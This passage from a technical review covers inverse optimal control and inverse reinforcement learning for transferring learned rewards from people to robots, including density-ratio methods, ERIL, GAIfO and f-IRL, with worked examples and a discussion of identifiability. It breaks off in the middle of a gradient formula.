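Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, credit Katja Mombaur and her colleagues with popularising this approach in the study of human motion. In 2010 Mombaur, Truong and Laumond studied what route a person takes to reach a given spot facing a given direction, and used the approach to make HRP-2, a Japanese humanoid robot, choose walking routes as a person would.

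According to the review *Optimization as Motion Selection Principle in Robot Action*, an earlier motion-capture study of seven people and more than 1,500 trajectories had found that walking paths are very similar across people and repetitions. This made a single shared cost plausible. Mombaur and her colleagues then captured human walking paths and fitted the cost's weights to them.

Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, restate the model. The walker is a point with a heading, and the state consists of position, heading, forward and sideways velocity, and turning speed. The controls are the forward, sideways and turning accelerations $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. The cost of a walk lasting $T$ seconds is

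$$\int_0^T \left( w_0 + w_1 u_1^2 + w_2 u_2^2 + w_3 u_3^2 + w_4 \psi^2 \right) dt,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the walker's heading and the direction of the goal. The last term makes the route to a place differ from the route back, as it usually does for people. Allowing sideways motion matters because people sidestep to nearby goals, which simpler models of walking as driving rule out.

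To use the fitted cost, the robot needs only the inner optimiser, which takes a start and a goal and computes the route with the lowest cost. The review describes the method as "rather efficient at least on a sample of test problems", but notes that someone has to choose the cost terms in advance and that the optimiser finds only local optima.

This case does transfer an objective from a person to a robot, but it relies on the strong assumption that both obey the same equations of motion. That assumption is tolerable when each is modeled as a point with a heading. The model has no legs, so a separate controller has to turn the route into steps, and nothing about human leg movement transfers.

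Maroger and colleagues later fitted the same terms to new data. Ten people walked to a table from ten starting positions in four orientations, and cameras tracked four markers on the pelvis at 200 Hz. The new model replaced the strict requirement to end at the goal with a penalty for missing it. Dividing the new weights by the weight on time makes the two fits comparable:

| Cost term | 2010 fit | 2021 fit |
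|---|---:|---:|
| Time taken | 1 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | about 0 |
| Facing away from the goal | 5.2 | 1.3 |

It would be hard to learn much about human preferences from these two columns. The 2010 weights imply that people avoid abrupt turning, while the 2021 weights imply that they hardly mind it. Both the people and the formulation changed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of this difference. Different mixtures of cost terms can also produce nearly the same route. The search may have stopped early, because three of the nine fitted weights, including those for missing the goal, are 10.00 to two decimals, which looks more like a starting value than a fitted one. Computing one route took 1.45 seconds on average, so testing one set of weights on all 40 routes takes about a minute.

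Others have applied the approach to whole bodies and arms. In *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions*, Clever and Mombaur (2016) used motion capture of a person crossing irregular stepping stones to generate optimised motions for two very different humanoids, iCub and HRP-2, but had not yet run the motions on the real robots. In *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, Park and Levine learned a reward from motion-captured running and used it to control a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom, which ran over rough ground and under strong sideways pushes. In *IOC Based Trajectory Generation to Increase Human Acceptance of Robot Motions*, Hoogerwerf, Bharatheesha and Clever fitted a weighted sum of physical cost terms to make a robot's movements more acceptable to the people working beside it.

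### Helicopter aerobatics

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues at Stanford took on a harder control problem. They recorded a pilot flying a radio-controlled helicopter and used the recordings to help find both a dynamics model and a cost function. The helicopter then performed a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel by itself.

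Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) give the fuller account in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. They logged states and control inputs at 100 Hz for 20 minutes of flight and fitted a rough dynamics model. The pilot then flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept the best five or so. Their algorithm treats each flight as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of the path the pilot intended, and infers that path. Averaging the flights would not work, because the helicopter might be unable to fly the resulting path.

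The aligned flights also served to correct the rough dynamics model along the path. In some manoeuvres, that model had mispredicted vertical acceleration by up to 3 g, probably because it ignored the air that the rotor sets in motion. The cost function penalises deviation from the inferred path, and an optimiser replans the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second.

On its first autonomous run of a complete airshow, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 m. Adding data from its own flights to the dynamics model reduced the error to 1.75 m. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The inferred path for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, worked on the first attempt after hand-written target paths had failed repeatedly.

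The 2010 system learned the target path, but Abbeel and colleagues chose the penalty for leaving it by hand. They found that a fairly wide range of penalties worked. The pilot and the computer also flew the same helicopter, so the objective was not transferred to another robot. It would be a poor candidate for transfer, since a helicopter with a weaker engine might be unable to follow the path. Of the two historical cases, only HRP-2 is an example of transfer, and the helicopter mainly shows how much a good dynamics model helps.

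### When the model is wrong

Fitting a reward with known dynamics makes most sense when demonstrations are scarce, a trusted model exists and someone needs to inspect the weights. The model predicts what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently, which the recordings don't show. Fitting a few weights also requires little data. Ziebart and colleagues note that the number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

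A wrong dynamics model distorts the weights, and the error may not be obvious from the fit. Suppose the engineer's model in the three-squares example wrongly allows a jump from any square to any other in one move. The best fit to the same four recordings then makes the middle square worth 0.29 more than the right one. Under this model, anyone who preferred the right square could have jumped there at once and stayed, so passing through the middle looks like a preference for the middle. A second robot that maximised this reward would stop at the middle square.

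A poor fit can reveal that the dynamics model is wrong. Even with its best weights, the model with jumps gives the most common recorded path a probability of 19%, compared with 75% under the correct model. The four recordings together are 64 times as likely under the correct model. A program could therefore use the recordings to choose between dynamics models as well as between rewards.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

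Herman and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They look for the weights and the dynamics that jointly maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[ \log \pi_{w,\hat P}(u_t \mid x_t) + \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t) \Big].$$

Here $P$ is the real dynamics and $\hat P$ is the demonstrator's belief about them. The second term is ordinary model fitting, which uses only transitions that occurred. The first term adds information about transitions that never occurred, because the demonstrator's choices depend on what they expect from the alternatives. If someone takes a long detour around a wood to reach a goal they clearly want, the wood is probably hard to cross. Keeping $\hat P$ separate from $P$ also allows for a demonstrator who is mistaken about the dynamics, although the experiments were run under the assumption that $\hat P = P$.

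Herman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated walk across a satellite image divided into squares. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the walker had to choose between short cuts through the trees and longer, more reliable routes. The method had to estimate two reward weights and 45 parameters of the dynamics. It needed far fewer demonstrations for a good fit than maximum causal entropy IRL with dynamics estimated beforehand, and its estimated dynamics were closer to the truth. When they transferred the reward and the dynamics to a second map, keeping the walker's body the same, the resulting policy also predicted the true walker's behaviour better.

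The method needs recorded actions, since both terms of the formula contain $u_t$. With states alone, a program would have to sum over every action that could have produced each transition. On the three squares this adds no difficulty, because each transition reveals the move. On a machine where several forces produce the same motion, the data constrain the dynamics less, and a false belief about friction can more easily be mistaken for a preference. By weighing the pole and timing its free swing, an engineer can determine much of the dynamics independently of anyone's preferences and leave only the uncertain parameters to the joint fit. Density-ratio methods instead replace the dynamics model with baseline transitions.

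## Fitting a reward from state transitions by density ratios

Uchibe and Doya compare the demonstrator's state transitions with baseline transitions from the same equipment. Gravity and friction affect both sets in the same way, so differences between them should come from what the demonstrator wanted. A single equation turns those differences into a reward, provided the demonstrator's choices fit a special model.

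### An agent that chooses its next state

The model is the *linearly solvable decision process*, which Emanuel Todorov introduced in 2007. Instead of choosing an action, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. Let $b(y \mid x)$ be the baseline probability of moving from $x$ to $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability the agent chooses instead. Each step earns

$$q(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,b(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

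where $q(x)$ is the state reward and the divergence is the price of steering away from the baseline. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets that price: the larger it is, the cheaper the steering. For a transition that never happens under the baseline the price is infinite, so the agent can't make the pole jump from hanging to upright in one step. Physics enters the model only through $b$.

Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, gives the derivation. With a sum over next states (an integral if they are continuous), the value function satisfies

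$$V(x) = q(x) + \max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\gamma V(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Maximising this while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1 gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{b(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\gamma V(y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} b(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\gamma V(y)}.$$

The agent takes the baseline and tilts it towards valuable states. With this $\pi$, the square bracket equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(x)$ for every $y$, so $V(x) = q(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(x)$. Taking the logarithm of $\pi/b$ and substituting for $\ln Z(x)$ gives the equation on which the whole method rests:

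$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)} = q(x) + \gamma V(y) - V(x).$$

The left side is the logarithm of the density ratio, which a program can estimate from the two tables. The right side contains two unknown functions, each of a single state, and the equation is linear in both. The sum $Z(x)$ no longer appears. OptV, which Dvijotham and Todorov published in 2010 for the same kind of decision process, has to compute this sum. They did so by dividing the state space into cells, which is impractical with more than a few variables.

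### Two states, forwards and backwards

Suppose there are only two states, L and G. The baseline goes from either state to L or G with probability 0.5 each. The discount factor is 0.9, the inverse temperature is 1, and the rewards are $q(L) = 0$ and $q(G) = 1$.

The demonstrator has the same choices in both states, so $V(G)$ exceeds $V(L)$ by the difference in reward, which is 1. The value equation for L becomes $V(L) = 0.9\,V(L) + \ln\frac{1+e^{0.9}}{2}$, which gives $V(L) = 5.48$ and $V(G) = 6.48$. The demonstrator goes to G with probability $e^{0.9}/(1+e^{0.9}) = 0.711$.

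| Transition | Baseline | Demonstrator | Log ratio | $q(x) + \gamma V(y) - V(x)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| L to L | 0.5 | 0.289 | −0.548 | 0 + 4.93 − 5.48 |
| L to G | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.352 | 0 + 5.83 − 5.48 |
| G to L | 0.5 | 0.289 | −0.548 | 1 + 4.93 − 6.48 |
| G to G | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.352 | 1 + 5.83 − 6.48 |

The calculation can also be run in reverse, using only the log ratios and the discount factor. The log ratios of the two transitions out of L differ by $0.352 + 0.548 = 0.9$. This must equal $0.9\,[V(G) - V(L)]$, so G is worth 1 more than L. The transition from L to L then gives $q(L) = 0.1\,V(L) - 0.548$, and the one from G to G gives $q(G) = 0.1\,V(L) + 0.452$. The rewards therefore differ by 1 for any $V(L)$. Setting $V(L)$ to zero gives rewards of −0.548 and 0.452, which are the original rewards shifted by a constant.

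If $\beta$ is also unknown, the calculation returns $\beta q$ and $\beta V$. Whoever reuses the reward must then choose its weight relative to the second robot's control penalty.

Real tables give only estimates of the ratios. With 300 demonstrated and 300 baseline transitions, divided evenly between the two starting states, the recovered difference of 1 would have a standard error of roughly 0.2. A pole's state is described by six continuous variables instead of being one of two values, so the program has to use data from neighbouring states by assuming that $q$ and $V$ are smooth.

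### Estimating the ratio, then the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* describes a two-step procedure. The first step estimates the density ratio. It would be a mistake simply to compare how often each transition occurs in the two tables. A skilled person keeps the pole near upright, while a random policy leaves it hanging, so the comparison would mostly reveal where the pole was. Uchibe and Doya therefore split the quantity they need into

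$$\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi(x,y)}{b(x,y)} - \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{b(x)},$$

and subtract the part that comes from being in different states.

They try several standard estimators. uLSIF writes the ratio as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on recorded data and chooses the weights that minimise the estimate's squared error. The true ratio is unknown, but the squared error expands into an average over the baseline table, an average over the demonstrations and a constant, so a single matrix calculation gives the weights. LogReg uses logistic regression to predict which of the two tables a transition came from. If the tables are equally long and the classifier gives a transition an 80% chance of being demonstrated, that transition is estimated to be four times as common in the demonstrations as in the baseline table. LSCDE estimates the two conditional densities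 by least squares, and a fourth method estimates them with a Gaussian process, a flexible model of smooth functions.

The second step fits $q$ and $V$. Each is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions of the state, and the program minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \Big[\hat q(x_j) + \gamma \hat V(y_j) - \hat V(x_j) - \hat R_j\Big]^2 + \text{penalties on the weights},$$

where $\hat R_j$ is the estimated log ratio of the $j$-th demonstrated transition, here with $\beta = 1$ and rewards instead of costs. The penalty on the reward weights is proportional to their absolute size, which drives many of them to zero and leaves a reward that people can read more easily. The penalty on the value weights is quadratic and keeps the calculation stable.

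### One classifier built from the reward and the value

In the two-step version, the ratio estimator works with pairs of states and needs many weights, although the final answer consists of two functions of one state. Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Direct inverse reinforcement learning with density ratio estimation*, remove this detour by building the equation into the classifier. The probability that a transition came from the demonstrator is

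$$\Pr(\text{demonstrated} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(f(x) + \hat q(x) + \gamma \hat V(y) - \hat V(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\hat q$ and $\hat V$ now stand for $\beta q$ and $\beta V$. The term $f(x)$ comes from a separate classifier trained on single states, which corrects for the two tables' different whereabouts. Training the transition classifier then yields the reward and the value function at once. In the two-state example $f$ is zero if both tables start equally often from each state, and a move from L to G should get a probability of $\sigma(0.352) = 0.587$. This is indeed $0.711/(0.711 + 0.5)$.

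On the simulated pendulum, the one-step version took about 2.5 minutes and the two-step versions took 4 to 9.5 minutes. The one-step version also recovered the observed policies better from small samples. Uchibe later replaced the bell-shaped functions with deep neural networks, which removed the need to choose features by hand.

### Tests on a simulated pendulum and on games

Uchibe and Doya knew the true cost in the pendulum simulation of *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, so they could measure the error of the recovered cost directly. The pole was 1 m long and weighed 1 kg, and its state was its angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. They used three costs: $1-\cos\theta$, the quadratic $\theta^2 + 0.2\,\omega^2$, and a bounded version of the quadratic that levels off far from upright. They also varied the random baseline policy and how they sampled states.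 Each method received 300 demonstrated and 300 baseline transitions.

They compared four versions of their own method with two versions of OptV. All four of theirs had smaller errors than both versions of OptV in every setting. The logistic version was best, though not significantly better than the uLSIF or LSCDE versions. The Gaussian-process version was sensitive to the baseline, because a standard Gaussian process can't represent a mixture of several kinds of random push.

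This test favours the method because Uchibe and Doya computed the demonstrator's transitions from the formula for $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the demonstrator obeyed the model exactly. The result shows that the method can solve the equation from a few hundred transitions, but people's behaviour may not satisfy the equation.

The Atari experiments in Uchibe's paper come closer to real behaviour because they use human play, 1.5 million frames from three people on six games. Policies trained on the recovered reward scored lower than policies trained on the game's own score, as expected with imperfect players. On Enduro and Seaquest, using the recovered reward and value function together gave slightly better results than the people achieved.

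For the board game Reversi, Uchibe was able to compare the density-ratio method with a neural-network form of maximum entropy IRL, which solves the forward problem repeatedly. The density-ratio method avoids that repetition and took 4.5 hours instead of 38.5, and the rewards from the two methods produced players of similar strength. A sampling-based method took 1.7 hours, but its players were slightly weaker. In all of these tests, the learner played the same game as the demonstrator.

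### Seven people and two poles

The study of seven people balancing a long and a short pole involves a real change of dynamics. Uchibe and Doya analysed data from five of these people and assumed that the five shared a baseline. They then tested whether each recovered cost explained anything beyond the data it came from, by solving the forward problem for that cost and calculating the likelihood of held-out transitions under the resulting behaviour.

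They report the likelihoods for two of the five. Subject 4's held-out recordings with the long pole fitted best under the cost estimated from that person's own long-pole training data. Subject 7's held-out recordings with both poles fitted best under the cost estimated from subject 7's long-pole data, so the long-pole cost predicted this person's behaviour with the short pole better than the short-pole cost did.

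This is the closest the patent comes to transferring a reward. The result is encouraging because a cost that only summarised long-pole movements shouldn't do so well on a pole that falls much faster. But it comes from one person, and the test measured prediction, not whether a controller could balance a pole using the carried-over cost. The short-pole recordings may also have been less informative, in which case almost any cost learned from cleaner data might have done better.

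Subject 7's estimated costs for the two poles were similar, while those of subject 5, who did poorly with the short pole, differed markedly. Subject 5 may have had the same goal with both poles but been unable to achieve it with the short one. This seems at least as likely as the explanation that skilled people pursue a consistent goal and others don't.

Uchibe and Doya (2021), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, applied a newer method to these recordings, this time including the people who had failed. They fitted a reward and a policy for each combination of person and pole. Subject 7's short-pole policy predicted that person's long-pole trials about as well as the long-pole policy did, but subject 4's short-pole policy predicted the long-pole trials badly. Uchibe and Doya suggest that subject 4 had different rewards for the two poles.

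This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than the patent's, because it reused policies on the other pole instead of computing new ones from the reward. A person whose goal stays the same should push differently when the pole is shorter, so a policy's failure on the other pole isn't evidence of a different goal.

### How much of the reward the ratio determines

In the two-state example the ratios fixed the reward up to a constant, but only because the discount factor was known. Suppose someone uses 0.5 instead of the true 0.9. The same ratios then imply that G is worth 1.8 more than L, and that its reward is higher by 1.8 as well, and the fit is still perfect. In general, a wrong discount factor $\gamma'$ fits exactly as well as the right one with the reward

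$$q'(x) = q(x) + \left(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma'} - 1\right)V(x).$$

The inferred reward includes part of the value function $V$. This is harmless on the first robot, but $V$ depends on that robot's dynamics, so the reward could produce the wrong behavior on a second one. On the simulated pendulum, Uchibe and Doya chose the discount factor by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest), and every method found the true one. Unrestricted functions would fit equally well with any discount factor, so the limited set of bell-shaped functions and the penalties must have made it possible to identify the true one. They are not guaranteed to do the same with data from a person.

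Moving bodies introduce a second ambiguity. The angle of a pole one time step from now follows almost exactly from its present angle and speed, and a push mainly changes the speed. One can therefore add any function of the angle to the value function and change the cost to compensate. For example, with the simulation's discount factor of 0.94, a cost of $1-\cos\theta$ for being off upright produces the same transitions as a cost of about 17 for each metre of height that the tip of the 1 m pole loses during the step, with the same amount subtracted for each metre it gains.

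This second ambiguity doesn't change the best policy, because the two costs differ by *potential shaping*. One cost equals the other plus the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. A controller for a shorter pole would therefore learn the same behaviour from either cost, as long as the time step and discount factor stay the same. But a plot of the recovered cost can't show whether a person dislikes a leaning pole or a falling one.

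Recent theory describes the ambiguity when the record includes actions and the reward may depend on them. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rewards compatible with a policy are exactly

$$R_f(x,u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(u \mid x) + f(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x,u)}[f(y)],$$

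with any function $f$ (subject to a mild technical condition). They estimate the policy first, select one reward from this family by least squares, and prove how fast the error shrinks as recordings accumulate. They are careful to say that the least-squares step picks a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity. The guarantee concerns that representative, which need not be the reward the demonstrator had. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) settles the matter by a normalisation chosen in advance, for example by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action, and also proves error bounds. Compared with these, the restriction to a reward $q(x)$ on states is a strong extra assumption, and it does most of the work of narrowing down the answer.

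### Luck, baselines and failures

A person can't set next-state probabilities directly, because they only choose an action, such as a push, and the result depends partly on chance. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example can only aim at a state, and each aim succeeds with probability 0.8. With the same rewards and an entropy-regularised policy, the demonstrator aims at G 63% of the time and arrives there 58% of the time. Putting these arrivals into the density-ratio equation gives a reward difference of 0.35, while the true difference is 1.

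The equation treats the misses as choices, so the demonstrator appears to care less. This may only shrink the reward if every state is equally unpredictable, but if the floor is slippery in some places and not in others, it could distort the relative rewards of those places.

Uchibe, in *確率推論による順・逆強化学習*, a set of lecture slides on forward and inverse reinforcement learning, shows the version for recorded actions next to the state-only one:

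$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(u \mid x)}{b(u \mid x)} = q(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x,u)}[V(y)] - V(x).$$

As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the expectation averages out the randomness in the transitions, and in the example it recovers the correct difference of 1. The two versions agree if each action leads to exactly one next state and no two actions lead to the same one. A stiff robot arm on a short time step nearly meets these conditions, while a person catching a wobbling object is further from meeting them.

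The baseline matters just as much. Without baseline data or a model, Uchibe and Doya replace $b$ with a uniform distribution and argue that a shift in the cost and value functions compensates. A shift can absorb a constant factor, but not the shape of the real baseline. Suppose an uncontrolled system drifts to G with probability 0.8, and a demonstrator with no preference lets it drift. With a uniform baseline, the equation gives G a value 1.54 higher than L. In the same way, recordings of a pole that keeps falling would suggest that the demonstrator prefers it to fall.

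Uchibe calls the method's heavy dependence on the baseline data a major limitation. In the Atari tests, he returned the game to each recorded state and tried a random action, so both tables covered the same states and the state classifier became unnecessary. On real equipment, someone would have to return the pole to each recorded angle and speed, which is hardly practical. Another option is to record the same body before and after training. The lecture slides mention recordings of a rat before and after it learned which lever to press on hearing a tone. The right baseline for a person performing an everyday task isn't obvious, because people don't move their arms at random, and those who try to still avoid discomfort.

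Finally, the fit treats every demonstrated transition as one the person intended, given the effort required, which is why Uchibe and Doya excluded recordings from people who never balanced the pole. A recording of someone who keeps losing control contains many transitions towards the floor. If the random policy makes fewer of them from the same states, the program will assign the floor a high value. Keeping only successful trials prevents this but discards information about what to avoid. It also favours lucky trials, which makes luck even harder to distinguish from choice.

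### What the patents cover

*Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a US patent granted on 19 January 2021, covers robots in its description, but all four of its independent claims are limited to web articles. In three of those claims, the result also goes to forward learning controllers "for another subject", a phrase that fits robots better than web articles.

Uchibe and Doya's application for the one-step method, as filed in 2017, does claim the robot procedure. Its tenth claim covers controlling a first robot through a task, estimating the reward and value functions from the recording, and giving both to the forward learning controller of a second robot. The office granted Uchibe and Doya's *Direct inverse reinforcement learning with density ratio estimation* (2021) on the same day as the other patent. Applicants often have to change their claims before a grant,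 so the granted claims may differ from the filed ones.

The real-robot experiment in that application doesn't carry out the tenth claim, because it tested the same robot from a new starting point. A wheeled robot with a camera had to reach a green target and ignore a red and a blue one. The state had eight variables: the direction and apparent size of each target and the two angles of the camera. Uchibe and Doya supplied the skilled and baseline policies and recorded ten trajectories from each starting point. They trained on four starting points and tested on a fifth, where the one-step method did significantly better than relative entropy IRL, which also needs no model of the dynamics.

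### Using the learner as the baseline

Uchibe and Doya applied the newer method, *entropy-regularised imitation learning* (ERIL), to the pole recordings. ERIL uses the learner's own transitions as the baseline, so there is no need to search for a good one. In each round, the learner tries the task, two classifiers compare its data with the expert's, and forward learning improves the policy. The baseline thus moves closer to the expert's data, and the comparison increasingly concerns the relevant states. This alternation makes ERIL similar to adversarial methods, in which a classifier and a learner are trained against each other.

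In each round, the model assumes that the expert receives

$$r(x) + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_L(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $\pi_L$ the learner's present one, and $H$ entropy. The constants $\kappa$ and $\eta$ set the bonus for randomness and the price of departing from the learner's policy. One classifier looks at states only. The other looks at the state, the action and the next state, and its formula contains $r$ and $V$ much as before, together with the probability the learner gave to the action. If the record has no actions, Uchibe and Doya set $1/\kappa$ to zero, and the formula becomes the 2017 classifier with the learner's data as its baseline. They also tried guessing the missing actions of the pole balancers with a learned model. For the short pole this gave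 worse predictions than leaving the actions out.

ERIL loses one advantage of the original method because it puts forward learning back inside the loop, so the learner needs a robot or a simulator to practise on. For the pole, Uchibe and Doya had to write down equations of motion with assumed masses. On six simulated robots, however, ERIL needed fewer interactions than five other imitation methods, partly because its inverse and forward steps share a value function.

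The physical test used Nextage, an upper-body robot made by Kawada Industries. Its left arm had to reach a metal can past two coloured blocks. The expert was the motion-planning program MoveIt!, which received the exact positions of the can and the blocks. The learner received only six joint angles and images from two cameras. The planner provided 20 trajectories for each of 12 arrangements, and the learner practised on 20 arrangements, eight of which the planner had never demonstrated. The final test used a new starting pose and a new position of the can.

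ERIL learned from the fewest interactions, performed best at the end, and came closest to the planner's trajectories in the test arrangements. Without the state classifier, it learned quickly at first but ended with worse performance. In simulation, where the expert and learner started from similar states, removing the classifier made no significant difference. So the classifier's correction for differences in the states that expert and learner visit helps when the learner starts somewhere the expert didn't, as a second robot normally does. However, the results are averages over only three runs, the planner and learner moved the same arm, and behaviour cloning and the other rivals received the same recorded actions as ERIL.

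Uchibe and Doya state that ERIL assumes identical dynamics for expert and learner. If the expert is a person and the learner a humanoid robot, the log ratio contains an additional term for the difference between their bodies, and the classifier can represent that term only through the reward and the value function. The estimated reward would then be high for fast movements that the person can make but a robot with weak motors cannot.

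One remedy is kinesthetic teaching, but Uchibe and Doya point out that people may not move naturally while guiding a robot's limbs. As future work, they propose a third classifier to estimate the difference in dynamics and remove it. The original density-ratio method can avoid the problem because its baseline can come from the demonstrator's body instead of the learner's. In that case, the second robot is needed only after the reward is fixed.

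## Fitting a reward by matching the states a robot visits

Like ERIL, a large family of methods uses the learner's own attempts as the baseline. The robot tries the task, a program compares the states the robot visited with the recorded ones, and the robot gets a higher reward for states that resemble those in the recording. These methods don't need a dynamics model or separate baseline data. However, the robot has to practise, often for thousands of attempts, and a second robot can't always use the learned reward.

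### The loop with a classifier

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) introduced GAIfO, the state-only counterpart of GAIL. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes several later methods as "GAIfO-style". The loop has five steps.

1. Start with a random policy and a random classifier network $D(x,y)$, which takes a state transition and outputs a number between 0 and 1.
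2. Run the policy and store the learner's state transitions.
3. Train the classifier to output 1 for the learner's transitions and 0 for the expert's, by reducing the loss $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log D(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(x,y))]$.
4. Improve the policy by forward reinforcement learning with the reward $-\log D(x,y)$, which is high for transitions that the classifier attributes to the expert.
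5. Go back to step 2 until the policy stops improving.

Most current software uses the opposite labels, 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. The reward is then $-\log(1-D)$. Combining the labels of one version with the reward of the other will train the robot to avoid the demonstrated behaviour.

Let $\rho_E(x,y)$ and $\rho_L(x,y)$ be the frequencies of a transition in the expert's and the learner's data. With the labels in the list, a perfectly trained classifier outputs $\rho_L/(\rho_L+\rho_E)$, so the reward equals

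$$-\log D(x,y) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\rho_E(x,y)}{\rho_L(x,y)}\right).$$

The reward is again a function of a density ratio, the expert's density divided by the learner's. A transition four times as common in the expert's data as in the learner's earns 1.61, an equally common one earns 0.69, and one the expert never makes earns zero. *PDM* (2026), a paper on legged robots, starts from the logarithm of this ratio, but the logarithm can drop sharply, so in practice the method uses a version that is never negative.

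If the reward is never negative and an episode ends when the robot falls, the robot gets more reward by staying upright, whether or not it moves like the expert. This may explain part of a good score on a walking benchmark.

In simulation, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL. On a pendulum swing-up task, it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning from observation failed, probably because its errors accumulated. GAIfO trains by interacting with the environment, so it gets feedback on the states its errors lead to. *DEALIO* (2021) describes the amount of interaction it needs as high.

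### Why the final reward can be useless

If the loop succeeds completely, the learner's transitions have the same frequencies as the expert's. The best classifier then outputs 0.5 for every transition, as Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *f-IRL*. The reward is therefore 0.69 everywhere, so a new robot that tries to maximise it learns nothing about the task.

The two-state example from the density-ratio method shows how this happens. The demonstrator prefers state G to state L and moves to G 71% of the time. Suppose the learner begins by choosing between them at random.

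| Transition | Share of demonstrator's data | Share of learner's data at first | Reward at first | Reward after a perfect match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L to L | 8% | 25% | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| L to G | 21% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| G to L | 21% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| G to G | 51% | 25% | 1.11 | 0.69 |

The first reward moves the learner in the right direction, but it isn't the demonstrator's reward. A learner that maximised it would go to G every time, more often than the demonstrator does. The next classifier would then give G-to-G transitions only 0.41 and any visit to L a very high reward. The reward at each stage shows only how the learner should change from its current behaviour.

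Real training stops short of a perfect match, so the last classifier usually still scores some states higher than others. To test whether this is enough to teach a new policy, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, trained policies from scratch on rewards produced by modern methods. The new policies were far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. Older methods such as maximum entropy IRL fully optimise a policy for every reward they propose, so their final reward has already produced the right behaviour once. GAIL and its relatives save time by improving the policy only slightly in each round, but this means they can't guarantee that their final reward would produce the right behaviour by itself.

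Sapora and colleagues got better results by averaging several reward networks, occasionally resetting the policy during training and using a more stable loss. They also added a potential-shaping term, chosen to make the new policy learn quickly. This term can't be learned by comparing the expert with the learner, because shaping leaves the difference between their total rewards unchanged.

A classifier's output can be nearly flat even when the learner has failed. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, examined a GAIL classifier trained on a simulated table game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to hit a ball. When they moved the peg away from the ball and kept everything else fixed, the output changed steadily in the right direction, since the expert stays close to the ball, but only between 0.52 and 0.50. The learner played badly and mostly drifted to the centre.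 The weak signal may not fully explain the poor play, because the learner could give commands five times as large as the expert's, and GAIL's classifier also takes actions as input.

### Keeping the reward separate from the classifier

Ni and colleagues use a classifier only to measure the mismatch and store the reward in a separate network $r_\theta(x)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Each round of their method, f-IRL, first trains an entropy-regularised policy on the current reward. The classifier then estimates the ratio $\rho_E(x)/\rho_\theta(x)$ by comparing the states this policy visits with the expert's. Finally, the method adjusts $\theta$ to bring the next policy's states closer to the expert's.

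For the last part, Ni and colleagues derive how the mismatch $L$ changes with the reward. They allow any f-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For runs of $T$ steps the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\beta}{T}\,\operatorname{cov}_\tau\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} h\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(x_t)}{\rho_\theta(x_t)}\right),\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_t)\right),$$

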